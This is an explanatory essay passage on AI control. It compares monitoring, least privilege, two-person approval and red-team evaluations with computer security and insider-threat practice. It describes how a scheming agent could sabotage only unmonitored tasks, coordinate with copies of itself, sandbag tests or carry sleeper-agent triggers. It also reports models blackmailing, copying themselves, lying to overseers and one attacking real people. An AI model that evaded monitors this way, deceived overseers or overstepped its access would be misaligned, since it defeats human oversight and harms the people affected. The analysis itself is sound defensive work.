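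A second difficulty is that an agent's code may later run with privileges the agent never had. The coding agent in the table can't access the model weights, but the training system can. If the agent could write to the training code, its edits would run with the training system's permissions. The Air Force panel faced a similar problem with operating systems that did things for users that the users could not do themselves. It wanted any program acting for a user to have only that user's permissions. A company can follow this rule while the agent tests its own code, but not after the company adopts that code into its own systems. The company then has to rely on review.

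### The trusted computing base and defence in depth

The Air Force panel counted any group of programs for which the system suspended its checks as part of the "security apparatus". Security engineers now call this apparatus the trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware and software that has to work correctly for the security rules to hold. "Trusted" here means that the system depends on a component, whether or not the component deserves trust. Engineers try to keep the base small and separate. In *Security Controls In The ADEPT 50 Time Sharing System*, Clark Weissman described building the security mechanism as an isolated part of the system so that people could scrutinise it for correctness.

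For the coding agent, the base includes the software that enforces permissions, the monitors, the stored logs and the means of shutting the agent down. It also includes anything that can change one of these. The panel was strict about this and wanted people with security clearances to write the security software in a protected environment, using programming tools that had been checked for hidden "trap doors". If an AI company's agents write most of its code, they may also write its monitoring software. Unless people keep the agents away from that software, or check it very carefully, the agents become part of the base that is supposed to constrain them.

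AI monitors fit the concept even less well. CSET describes "trusted models" as older, less capable models that researchers understand better. They may make mistakes, but researchers need to be confident that they aren't pursuing goals of their own. That confidence rests on a judgement about the model's likely behaviour, which is much weaker than the verification the Air Force panel wanted. Companies also don't always use older models as monitors. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) report in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that AI monitors are now the main oversight of agents inside AI companies, and that companies often build them from their own internal models.

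Companies combine several safeguards because no single one is reliable enough, an approach security engineers call defence in depth. Weissman treated security as a problem for the whole system, including hardware, communications and personnel as well as software. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that concentrating on a few mechanisms, especially ones that seem impossible to defeat, can create false confidence. For a coding agent, the layers might be alignment training, narrow permissions, a monitor, human review and limits on outgoing data.

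Extra layers of defense add little if they share a blind spot, as the agent and its monitor may if they are copies of one model. The layers should also do different jobs, such as containment and detection. Companies rushed to lock down their agents after several broke out of tests and reached real systems in the summer of 2026. Ritika Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, objects that companies' ability to detect such problems has not kept pace, and that nobody can contain what they can't see. This seems right where the containment might have holes, as is usually the case, because a company that relies on containment alone won't know when it has failed.

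### Coverage, recall and time to response

Google DeepMind (2026) uses AI "supervisors" to review its agents' reasoning, plans and actions. It measures how well this works by coverage (the fraction of the agents' activity monitored), recall (the fraction of misaligned behaviour caught) and time to response (how long it takes to act on a problem).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's agents perform 1,000,000 tasks a week and that 10 of them are sabotage. The company monitors 90% of all tasks. The monitor flags 95% of the sabotage it sees, along with 0.1% of the harmless tasks. On average:

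sabotage caught = 10 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 8.55

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.90 × 0.001 ≈ 900

Of the 1.45 acts of sabotage that get through in an average week, one is never monitored and 0.45 get past the monitor. The company also has to review about 909 alerts. Fewer than 1% of them are real, because harmless tasks outnumber sabotage by about 100,000 to one and the monitor wrongly flags one harmless task in a thousand. At ten minutes per alert, the review takes about 151 hours a week, which is nearly four people's full-time work.

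Small changes to the numbers have quite different effects:

| Change | Sabotage caught per week | False alarms | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.55 | 900 | 151 |
| Monitor every task | 9.5 | 1,000 | 168 |
| Flag all the sabotage seen | 9 | 900 | 151 |
| Cut the false alarm rate to 0.01% | 8.55 | 90 | 16 |

In this example, closing the gap in coverage catches more sabotage than perfecting the monitor. Cutting false alarms doesn't make the monitor flag more sabotage, but it may matter most in practice, because a company that can't review every alert may miss sabotage the monitor has flagged. If reviewers had time for only 50 of the 909 alerts and picked them at random, they would find a real case about once every two weeks. Starting with the most suspicious alerts would be more sensible, but it helps only if the monitor ranks them well.

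The calculation also assumes that sabotage is equally likely in monitored and unmonitored tasks. A scheming agent that could tell them apart might sabotage only the unmonitored tenth, and the monitor would catch nothing, however high its recall. This is why complete mediation matters in security. monika_j and Hobbhahn want independent evaluators to check a company's claim that its monitors cover every internal use of its agents.

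Recall is harder to check than coverage. The company can count false alarms by reading the alerts, but it can't count sabotage that nobody noticed. It has to estimate recall from attacks it stages itself, for example with a red team, and real sabotage may look different. Recall may also fall as models change. In pre-release model tests for AISI, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

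The real number of sabotage attempts might be zero. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees* reports that Google DeepMind ran a prototype monitor over one million coding tasks and found overzealous agents but no malice.

### Blocking an action or reviewing it later

A monitor can check an action before it takes effect and block it, or it can read the records afterwards and raise an alert. Google DeepMind plans for both, and its prototype used the second method. Reviewing afterwards is cheaper and doesn't slow the agents down, and it is enough if the company can undo the damage.

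Saltzer and Schroeder discussed "compromise recording", which means reliably recording a breach instead of preventing it. Their example was an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get at the papers, but only by damaging the cabinet, so the owner will know. This may be enough to protect a tactical plan, because an army that knows the enemy has its plan can make another. They wrote that computer systems rarely relied on this approach, since a clever intruder could undo the damage and alter the records. An AI agent that can edit its own logs poses the same problem, so the company running it has to keep the logs where the agent can't reach them.

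Review after the fact works only if the response arrives before the harm becomes permanent. If the coding agent slips a flaw into a program that won't run until Friday, an alert read on Wednesday is soon enough. If the agent sends the model weights to an outside server, the company can't get them back, even if an alert arrives a minute later. Irreversible actions therefore need safeguards that can block them beforehand.

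The speed of AI agents leaves less time for review. Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team, told Fortune that AI is "systematically different from humans", and the magazine notes that agents might act far faster and on a larger scale than a rogue employee. A one-day delay in review may be tolerable when one person is copying documents by hand, but thousands of agents can do much more in that time.

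In the example above, blocking everything would hold up about 900 harmless tasks a week until someone cleared them, and every monitored task would have to wait until the monitor had checked it. A practical compromise is to block only a short list of irreversible actions, such as sending large files outside the company or deleting backups, and to review the rest later. The company can also make more actions reversible. If it keeps backups that the agent can't delete, it can restore a lost database, so later review may be enough.

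### Other meanings of "control" within security

Security specialists used the word "control" long before AI control research did, usually in a narrower sense. In the late 1960s a US Defense Department task force studied how to protect secrets on shared computers, and Ware edited its report, *Security Controls for Computer Systems*. The plural is still common. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a long catalogue of "security controls", SP 800-53, in which each control, such as least privilege, is a single safeguard or countermeasure.

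A company can have hundreds of security controls and still not have its AI under control. An auditor may confirm that every safeguard on a list is in place, but that doesn't establish what a capable model could do despite them.

"Access control" is even narrower. Anderson's study defines it as the checks that validate a user's right to use a computer system. A company might use it to stop the coding agent from accessing the model weights, but these checks don't cover the quality of the code the agent is allowed to write.

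In "command and control", "control" can refer to the attacker's power. The Air Force panel used the phrase in its military sense, for the systems through which commanders direct their forces. Security specialists now use it mainly for the channel through which an attacker sends instructions to compromised machines, and ATT&CK lists it among attackers' tactics. If a security analyst reports command and control traffic from the coding agent's computer, an intruder may be directing that computer.

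## What AI control takes from insider-threat practice

Most computer security tries to keep intruders out, but insider-threat practice, also called personnel security, deals with people who already have authorized access. AI control borrows the idea that the adversary may be a trusted member of staff, along with some of the usual safeguards. Some of these safeguards transfer better than others because employers developed them for people, who have careers and reputations and can't be copied.

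### Who counts as an insider

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines an insider in *Defining Insider Threats* as "any person who has or had authorized access to or knowledge of" an organisation's resources. This includes contractors, suppliers, repair staff and people who have left the organisation. CISA's definition of the threat covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", and the federal definition in NIST's *insider threat* glossary entry uses the same words. One of CISA's examples of unintentional harm is an employee who mistypes an email address and sends a sensitive document to a competitor.

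AI control centres on deliberate harm. If a coding agent deleted a database because it misread an instruction, control researchers would call that an accident, but an official insider programme would count the same mistake by an employee as an insider incident. The narrower focus makes sense for designing safeguards, since an agent trying to get around them is the harder case. But it makes statistics about human insiders less useful, because they often include careless insiders and so provide little evidence of how common deliberate betrayal is.

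*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) defines an insider as a person who "betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways". This definition fits AI control better, and the paper notes that it works for AI if "entity" replaces "person". Paul Martin used to run the British government's centre for protective security, and Sarah Mercer is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute. On their view, trusting anyone with access to something valuable creates insider risk.

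### Comparing human and AI insiders

Martin and Mercer propose a single classification for human and AI insiders. They take five of its dimensions from case histories of people and add vulnerability, physicality and accountability.

| Dimension | Human insider | AI insider |
|---|---|---|
| Intentionality | May or may not know the act is illicit | Harmful aims may come from design, instructions or neither |
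| External influence | May act alone or for a foreign state | Outsiders may manipulate or direct it |
| Covertness | The best may never be found | Fast, and may have learned from past insider cases |
| Timing | Usually turns after joining | May change after new data or altered prompts |
| Access | Tends to grow over the years | Often very broad from the start |
| Vulnerability | Fraud, pressure, disinformation | Manipulation by less well understood means |
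| Physicality | Can act directly on objects | Mostly works through other systems, for now |
| Accountability | Can face prosecution | Nobody has settled who answers for it |

They acknowledge that the dimensions overlap. Hiding something, for instance, implies some intention to deceive. They are reluctant to say that a language model deceives anyone deliberately, because it lacks consciousness or self-awareness in the human sense, but a security team has to deal with the concealment whether or not it is deliberate.

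Martin and Mercer describe their own field, personnel security, as immature and somewhat neglected compared with cybersecurity, and write that many of its established practices have little empirical support. Practitioners still struggle to find valid and reliable predictors of who will become an insider. Certain personality traits, such as narcissism, are associated with only a slightly higher risk. The record is also incomplete, because the most successful insiders have never been caught. AI control is therefore borrowing methods that have a long history of use but, in many cases, little evidence that they work.

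Insider-threat guidance can be a useful source of questions. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) drafted a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) for a coding agent at a fictional robotics company. They then compared it with official British guidance on insider risk. The comparison showed that the draft placed little emphasis on leaks of commercial secrets and did not consider that the agent might influence employees or make a disloyal employee more capable.

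According to the British guidance, a person needs capability, opportunity and motivation before doing harm. An employer can try to reduce all three, while a company that relies on AI control assumes that the AI is motivated to do harm and works on reducing the other two. The safety case intentionally had little on motivation because it assumed that the agent was misaligned.

### Vetting before access

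Before trusting a job applicant, an employer may check identity documents, criminal records, qualifications and past jobs, and sometimes debts or links to hostile groups. Martin and Mercer find that none of these checks applies directly to an AI model. A model has no criminal record, although they suggest that a body such as the UK's AI Security Institute could keep records of wrongdoing by AI systems. The closest equivalent to a CV is the model card, in which the developer describes the model's purpose and test results. The country where developers built the model may correspond to nationality, and its training data to a person's associates.

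These analogies are loose, and the one between a CV and a model card is perhaps the weakest. A person's history is evidence because it shows how they behaved over many years, often when nobody was assessing them. A new model has no such history, and its developer writes the model card.

Testing is where a model offers more than any applicant could. No employer can put an applicant through thousands of staged temptations, and the applicant would soon notice the pattern. A company can give each test to a fresh copy of the model that has no memory of the others. If the tests are independent and the model never misbehaves, a standard statistical rule gives an upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour, with 95% confidence:

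upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ number of tests

If a model takes no bad actions in 3,000 tests, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of bad actions at about 0.1%. That would be an extraordinary amount of evidence about a person, but it still allows as many as 1,000 bad actions in a million similar tasks. The rule also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does at work, but a scheming model may not.

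Someone who passes accurate vetting can still become a threat later. Martin and Mercer note that most known human insiders turned after they joined, rather than joining as deliberate infiltrators. US agencies are accordingly authorized to investigate people after hiring as well as before, and the National Insider Threat Task Force, in its *Insider Threat Guide* (2024), tells them to know the rules for "continuous evaluation" of people with security clearances.

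A model with fixed weights doesn't develop workplace grievances as an employee might, but its behavior can change if the developer updates it, staff repeatedly adjust its instructions, or its memory changes. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, warns that a malicious document can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and affect an unrelated task weeks later.

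Infiltration may also be a bigger part of the problem for AI than for people, because a model may arrive with a harmful tendency that nobody has noticed. Martin and Mercer cite "sleeper agent" experiments, in which researchers trained models to start acting maliciously on a certain date and alignment training failed to remove the deception completely. A probation period that ended before that date would have revealed nothing wrong. The company should therefore repeat its tests after every update, although repetition doesn't help with a trigger the tests never include.

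### Need-to-know and separation of duties

Under the need-to-know rule, even people with a security clearance may see only the information their current job requires. This rule is the personnel version of least privilege. Employers commonly apply it through roles, so a systems administrator has permissions that a receptionist lacks.

Role-based permissions fit AI agents badly. Some companies give an agent the same permissions as the employee it works for, but *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI agents* (Kahn, 2026) reports three problems that Four Flynn, Google DeepMind's vice president of security and privacy, sees with this. In automated work, it may be unclear whom the agent is working for. One agent may also do tasks that belong to several roles, and companies may want to use the same agent in many processes. Flynn would prefer permissions that change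 with the task, so that an agent could open a database for one job and be refused access minutes later during another.

Granting and withdrawing access for each task would be intolerable for most employees, who would spend the day waiting for it, but software can change permissions instantly. Employees who move to another department also remember what they learned in the last one. With AI agents, a company can start each job with a copy that has never seen the previous job's files, though this advantage disappears if the agents share notes.

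Human employees and AI systems both tend to gain access over time. Employers often forget to cancel old permissions when somebody changes jobs, and some insiders seek new ones. Martin and Mercer suggest that an AI insider might persuade a manager to widen its access by claiming that it needs this to do its work. The manager may find the claim hard to assess because it will often be true.

Separation of duties divides a sensitive process among several people, so that none of them can complete it alone. In a finance department, the person who approves a supplier should not also send the payments. For coding agents, the equivalent is to have different agents or people write, test and release the code. A company that gives one agent the whole process because it can do every step removes this separation, usually without anyone deciding to. Assigning the steps to three copies of the same model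 formally restores the separation, but the amount of protection depends on how independent the copies are.

### Approval by a second person

Some actions are sensitive enough that an employer wants two people to agree to them. The rule works because two employees are unlikely to be disloyal at the same time:

P(both disloyal) = P(first disloyal) × P(second disloyal | first disloyal)

Suppose, for illustration, that one employee in 1,000 is disloyal and that employees become disloyal independently. The chance that two randomly chosen employees are both disloyal is then one in a million. A disloyal employee could try to recruit the colleague they are paired with, but would have to raise the subject first, and the colleague may report it.

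Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that a particular model is scheming, and that one copy has to approve what another copy does. If the first copy is scheming, the second very probably is too, since they have the same weights. The chance that both are scheming is therefore still close to one in 1,000, and requiring the second copy's approval gives almost no protection against scheming. The copies may be able to coordinate without communicating, because each could work out what the other would do. A second copy can still catch careless mistakes, and different instructions may make it behave differently, so this calculation describes the worst case.

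Martin and Mercer recommend having models from different vendors check each other's output, much as colleagues may notice one of them acting strangely. This should reduce the overlap, though probably not to zero, because developers train their models on similar data with similar methods. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, warns in Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* that a monitor might also fail to report another model "because it's protecting its peer", which would defeat the purpose of having AI supervisors.

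A human approver avoids the problem of shared weights but can't review actions as fast as an AI can take them. Barrett and colleagues list among the unresolved objections to their safety case that an AI could act faster than its overseers can respond, however visible its actions are. They rate this objection high in severity. People can approve a few important actions a day with some care, but if they have to approve hundreds, they are likely to start clicking "yes" without reviewing them, and the second signature then provides little protection.

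### Monitoring, deterrence and response

In October 2011 President Obama ordered US agencies that use classified networks to set up programmes to deter, detect and mitigate insider threats. The order appears in the National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011).

For detection, the national policy requires agencies to monitor what people do on classified networks, evaluate their personnel security records, train employees to report concerns and analyse the resulting information centrally, because no single office has all the information about an employee. The National Insider Threat Task Force advises agencies to bring together security, human resources, the inspector general and several other offices. It also advises involving lawyers at every stage, since the programmes look into people's personal as well as professional lives.

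An AI agent is easier to monitor than an employee because it has no life outside work, and a company can record every command it runs and any reasoning it writes down. That reasoning may not reflect how the model actually reached its decision, but an employer has no comparable record for a person. With an AI agent, though, the company can't rely on a colleague to notice that somebody has become secretive or started living beyond their salary. Security teams don't yet know what the equivalent signs would be for a model.

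AI control and insider-threat practice face the same central difficulty. An insider uses valid permissions, so harmful activity looks much like ordinary work. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), Mika Aalto, the head of a security training company, compares detecting it to finding "needles in boxes of needles".

Deterrence transfers least well to AI. An employee who steals secrets risks losing their job and reputation and going to prison, so employers let staff know that anyone who steals is likely to be caught. Martin and Mercer's version for AI aims to deter outsiders by making them expect that any attempt to plant or recruit an AI insider will fail and become public, but it does not deter a model acting for itself.

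A company could threaten a model with retraining or deletion, but the threat works only if the model cares about avoiding these outcomes, which would also give it an extra reason to hide its behaviour. CISA explains that many malicious insiders want to "get even" after a disappointment such as a missed bonus. Treating employees fairly may therefore prevent some betrayals, but this has no clear counterpart for models. Martin and Mercer wonder whether it would help to tell a model that it is a happy, loyal employee, given evidence that flattery affects models' performance, but it would be unwise to rely on this as a safeguard.

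When an employer catches an insider, it can suspend the person's access, investigate, dismiss and perhaps prosecute. Most of these steps have a technical equivalent, but dismissing a model is a much bigger decision because thousands of other copies share its weights, and suspending them all could stop most of the company's work. The agent's work also remains after the agent is removed. For their fictional company, Barrett and colleagues treat code in products that have already shipped as a separate problem.

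Investigators can go much further with a model than with a person. They routinely put a model back in an earlier situation to find out what would have changed the outcome, which is impossible with an employee. This is how the AI Security Institute studied Mythos 5's attack on outsiders after July 2026.

### The gap in American insider programmes

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues argue in their June 2026 memo, *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, that the US government should treat AI models in sensitive posts as potential insiders. The memo comes from Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, and the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. They reduce the official definitions of an insider to a two-part test. An insider has authorised access to important resources and takes actions that can damage national security, intentionally or not.

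The evidence for access is strong. The US military now runs AI models on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil platform has more than 1.3 million users. The memo's evidence of harmful action comes mostly from experiments in which models sabotaged work, tried to copy themselves or lied to their overseers. The memo adds that models make ordinary mistakes, which also count under the official definitions.

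Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment: How LLMs Could Be Insider Threats* placed models in invented companies, gave them access to email, and arranged a conflict between the company's plans and the model's goal or continued operation. Some models responded with blackmail. Martin and Mercer describe an earlier experiment with a similar design, in which a model managing investments received an inside tip, traded on it despite being told that management disapproved, and then consistently hid the reason from its manager.

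Researchers built these situations to tempt the models, so the results show what the models of the time could do under pressure, not how often they would do it in an office. Pistillo and colleagues make the same reservation. Later, in 2026, Mythos 5 attacked real people, which is more serious than blackmailing fictional ones, but it did so while pursuing its assigned task, not to save itself. Google DeepMind told Axios that most of the incidents flagged in its review of a million coding tasks were misunderstandings or overeagerness.

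Pistillo and colleagues claim that existing insider programmes leave a gap for AI models because most refer to "a person" or "personnel". This is true of the most relevant texts, since CISA's definition covers "any person" and the national policy applies to employees and contractors. The gap may be narrower in practice, because agencies have other security rules for software and may already log what an agent does on their networks. But an insider programme also sets out who investigates and who can withdraw access, and perhaps nobody has that job for an AI model.

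CISA revised its guide to insider threats in September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*, the new material on AI covers its use to manipulate or deceive. The material does not treat AI systems as insiders, though several security executives told SecureWorld that AI insiders were the more urgent problem.

The memo has three recommendations:

- Agencies should test models adversarially in the circumstances where they will work.
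- They should monitor the models continuously, and report and block misaligned actions promptly.
- They should adopt control measures that prevent harm even from a model that gets past the tests and the monitoring.

Its boldest claim is that the risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. This is true of the damage, since a leak does the same harm whoever sent the document, but much less true of how the risk arises. If one in 1,000 people is disloyal, an agency with 1,000 employees should expect about one traitor among 999 loyal colleagues who might notice something. If the agency instead runs 1,000 copies of a model that has a one in 1,000 chance of scheming, the average number of traitors is the same. But there will almost always be none, and in the remaining case all 1,000 copies could be traitors, with no loyal colleagues to notice.

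Barrett and colleagues ran into the same problem. Their safety case relied on an assumption they had carried over, that overseeing an AI is as effective as overseeing a person. They withdrew that assumption because it lacked evidence and because AIs differ from people in speed and volume of output.

Obama's order forbids insider programmes from trying to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. An employee who reports a crime through the proper channel may be exercising a right. Pistillo and colleagues propose no equivalent right for a model, and they list whistleblowing by a model among the misaligned actions that could amount to a leak.

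Their recommendations also treat the two risks differently. For models, they replace background checks with adversarial testing and leave out deterrence. That seems the right approach. The resemblance is a good reason to include AI agents in insider programmes, but it doesn't justify applying the rules for employees unchanged.

### Google DeepMind's decision

Google DeepMind adopted the insider-threat comparison as company policy on 18 June 2026, when it published its AI Control Roadmap. Shah and Flynn (2026) explain in *Securing the future of AI agents* that the company still relies on alignment as its main defence, but plans its security as though untrusted agents might be rogue employees with office access. The policy concerns agents working inside Google, where a failure could affect the company's own research and systems before any customer was involved.

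Under part of the policy, the company gives agents more permissions as it verifies their behaviour, much as an employer gradually gives a new employee more responsibility. This is a sensible way to find careless or overeager agents, but it offers less protection against a patient schemer. Similarly, promoting employees on merit does not protect against a patient spy. Robert Hanssen rose to a senior post at the FBI while passing counterintelligence secrets to a foreign state.

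Under the roadmap's other main rule, DeepMind plans to strengthen its safeguards as models become more capable, with separate scales for a model's ability to evade detection and its ability to carry out an attack. A more capable model can therefore require closer supervision even if it has no record of misbehavior. This rule has no real parallel in an office, where employers often supervise their most capable people least.

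Rohin Shah also wants the safeguards to catch less obvious forms of sabotage. He told Kahn that an agent could do harm by persuasion, hiding flaws in the results it presents so that people reach the wrong conclusions. Access rules offer little protection against this because presenting results is the agent's job.

DeepMind labels the roadmap version 0.1 and has told Axios that truly dangerous autonomous agents aren't here yet. Flynn said in June that a significant part of the roadmap was already in place, including work on access control and monitoring agents' reasoning. Shah and Flynn offer it as a possible model for other companies, but no law requires those companies to follow it, and DeepMind can change it.

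## What a red-team control evaluation can show

In a control evaluation, a red team plays the part of a scheming model and tries to cause a specified harm while the safeguards are running. The red team is needed because a coding agent's record of good behaviour can't establish that the agent is controlled.

### A red team in the model's place

The evaluators first name the harm, such as the model's weights leaving the company's servers. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, the red team then takes control of every model that might be scheming, and a blue team runs the defences. In Redwood Research's version, the red team looks for a strategy that the model could follow, then trains the model to carry out the steps, so the test combines human planning with the model's own skills.

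The safeguards get two scores. Attack runs measure how often the red team causes the harm, and ordinary runs, in which the model does its normal job, measure how much useful work it still completes. Suppose that with no safeguards the coding agent finishes 90 of 100 tasks, and the red team succeeds in 60 of 100 attacks. With one set of safeguards, the agent finishes 85 tasks and the red team succeeds in 2 attacks. With a stricter set, the agent finishes 30 tasks and the red team succeeds in 1 attack. The stricter set is slightly safer but prevents the agent from completing most of its work. CSET would also count the time of the skilled people who review the agent's actions, since a company has a limited number of them.

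Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, add a judge. The red team proposes a way the safeguards might fail and a test for it. The blue team can object that the proposal is unfair, and the judge decides whether the test goes ahead. If the safeguards fail the test, the blue team has to repair them and a new round begins. The process ends when the red team has no more proposals that the judge will accept. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had tried this extensively.

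The red team provides the malicious intent, so the evaluators only have to measure the model's capability. This is the method's main advantage, because a scheming model could pass a test of its propensity to misbehave by behaving well. Redwood Research also advises evaluators not to rely on a model's internal workings, or on theories of how its training will generalize to new situations, because the evaluators' assumptions about scheming models may be wrong.

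If a second AI model monitors the first, however, the evaluation again depends on propensity, because the red team's failure shows little unless the monitor is honest. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) points out that the developer has to argue separately that the monitor is trustworthy. Redwood Research uses weaker, trusted models as monitors because it thinks that, without a research breakthrough, developers can confidently rule out scheming only in models that are incapable of it.

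### From the red team's failure to the model's

If the red team succeeds in a fair test, the safeguards have a hole. If it fails, the company would like to conclude that the model would fail too, but this follows only with four further premises:

1. The red team is at least as able as the model to cause this harm.
2. The red team has at least the model's access and knowledge.
3. The test resembles the deployment.
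4. The company's staff respond to alarms as the test assumed.

The hardest premise to establish is that the red team is more capable than the model. Balesni and colleagues know of no reliable way to demonstrate this, though they give reasons to think it plausible for now. A red team can learn from a failed attempt and try again, while a model that fails will often get caught. The red team can also take its time and use other AI models as assistants. Some of these advantages may be shrinking. In 2024 Redwood Research relied partly on models doing little reasoning they didn't write down, but AISI has since found agents becoming harder to monitor.

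At some point the model may be better than its testers. Clymer and colleagues warn that a system with superhuman outputs might also produce superhuman plans for evading control that no red team would think of. They note that such a system might not be able to devote much of its computing power to planning an escape while it works, but they are unsure how far this argument extends. Redwood Research accepts that control evaluations may well fail for a model that is wildly superhuman at hacking or persuasion. It expects the first very useful models to lack such skills, and superhuman skill at Go, for example, would do no harm. A red team that finds no attack can't tell from that result whether none exists or whether the model could find one that the team missed.

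A related problem is sandbagging, where a model hides its abilities in tests. A red team that uses the model's own skills will underestimate the danger if the model sandbags. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* with two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which performed below their ability on certain tests, and the other had to identify those two. The second team classified only one of the five models correctly. After it was allowed to train the models, it classified two correctly.

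Training worked much better against sandbagging. A single correct worked example from the test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the honest models as well, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This matters less for a control evaluation, because the testers need the model's full ability and don't need to know whether it was honest.

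The researchers had trained the models to underperform, and they warn that a model with its own reasons for holding back may be harder to restore. The tests also had clear right answers, which many real tasks lack. Balesni and colleagues add that the worked examples must come from someone at least as capable as the model. In their example, a model solves physics problems best by simulation, but all its worked examples use algebra, so the training may steer it away from its best method. Sandbagging is therefore hardest to cure in models stronger than their testers, because there may be nobody who can write good enough examples.

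A red team needs motivation as well as skill. Finding a serious flaw can delay a product, which creates a conflict of interest for testers who own shares in the company. Balesni and colleagues suggest paying testers for the flaws they find, or bringing in outsiders such as government institutes.

Access and knowledge are easier to deal with, because the company can give the testers more of both. A coding agent that has worked in the company's code for months may know it better than testers who arrived last week, but the company can show the testers how the safeguards work, which it may have kept from the agent. For tests of whether a model could manipulate people, *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) even proposes allowing the red team private information about the person standing in for the target. Rein and Kaufman describe a test of OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents,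 as it stood in July 2026, in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026). One tester from the evaluation nonprofit METR and one from Redwood Research had three weeks and deep access to OpenAI's internal systems, and they found several new vulnerabilities in the monitoring.

A red team that knows about the safeguards may make them look worse than they are, which is safer than making them look better. But the red team can lose its advantage over the agent if the agent learns about the safeguards after the test. Balesni and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the details of the safeguards secret and preventing copies of the model from sharing what they learn about them.

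Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that a clean test, however long, puts no upper limit on the rate of harm in deployment unless some further assumption connects the two. All the harm might come from a situation that hardly ever occurs in the test but occurs daily in deployment. Redwood Research's answer is to test the actual model with the actual safeguards, on the tasks the company plans to give it. This is quite feasible for a coding agent, since the company owns the environment and can copy it. But Balesni and colleagues consider some gap between test and deployment unavoidable, and expect it to grow as AI systems take on more complex tasks. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* suggests leaving a safety margin large enough to absorb it.

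The premise about staff is easy to overlook because people in a test know to expect something. In ordinary work, reviewers may go months without seeing a real attack and become less careful. Companies can run surprise drills, as they do for fires. It is harder to be sure what management will do. Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* predicts that many people with a stake in the model will be deeply opposed to shutting it down, and that customer contracts may penalise the company when the model is unavailable. It recommends that companies commit to a shutdown in advance and write an exception into those contracts. Such a commitment helps, but the company can break it. Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* argues that planners must also consider developers who knowingly keep deploying a scheming model.

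### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a red team makes 300 independent attempts to cause the named harm and every one fails. The rule of three, which earlier gave a limit on a model's misbehaviour in vetting tests, now gives one on the red team's success:

95% upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ 300 = 1% per attempt

If the true rate were 1%, a run of 300 failures would happen about one time in 20. The true rate may also be far lower, or zero.

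The 1% limit holds only if the 300 attempts are independent. Kaur, who works at the security firm APIsec, warns that an expert who makes a hundred attempts, adjusting each in light of the last, has run one trial, not a hundred. To get 300 trials of that kind, the evaluators would have to start again 300 times with no shared notes. Trying one strategy on 300 different tasks would take less effort, but the 1% limit would then apply only to that strategy. The limit also rises if the tasks are similar. For example, if the 300 attempts fall into 30 groups of ten, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide roughly as much information as 158 independent ones, and the limit becomes about 1.9%.

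Kaur also wants evaluators to measure how good their testing procedure is by trying it on a model known to have the dangerous ability. The equivalent in a control evaluation would be to try the red team on safeguards with a known flaw. Say the red team breaks through flawed safeguards nine times in ten and sound ones, perhaps by a fluke, one time in ten. If it then fails to break through the safeguards being evaluated, the odds that they are flawed fall by a factor of nine. If the red team has never been tested against a known flaw, it may have failed because it isn't very good.

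Even a 1% chance per attempt may be far too high. If the model can make 1,000 attempts at that rate without anyone noticing, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.99^1000 ≈ 99.996%

To bring this down to about 1%, the rate would have to be one in 100,000 per attempt. Supporting that by testing alone would take almost 300,000 clean attempts, three times what Kaur treats as feasible.

Now suppose that the company is watching. Each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, and the company catches the model 95% of the time and withdraws it for good. In the remaining 4% of cases the attempt fails unnoticed and the model can try again. The chance that it ever succeeds is:

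0.01 + 0.04 × 0.01 + 0.04² × 0.01 + … = 0.01 ÷ 0.96 ≈ 1.04%

The safeguards are no better at stopping a single attempt than before. The risk falls from near certainty to about 1% because the model rarely gets a second attempt. This is why Redwood Research counts catching the model as a win. With the success rate held at 1% and no limit on the number of attempts, the result depends on detection as follows:

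| Attempts the company catches | Chance that the model ever succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 2.0% |
| 95% | 1.04% |
| 99% | 1.00% |

Even poor detection helps a great deal, as long as the company acts on what it detects. Beyond a certain point, better detection adds almost nothing, because the first attempt alone has a 1% chance of succeeding. To reduce the risk further, the company has to make each attempt less likely to succeed. A model that expects only one attempt would wait for its best opportunity, so the 1% should be the chance of success at the best opportunity the red team can find. An average over easy and hard opportunities would be too optimistic.

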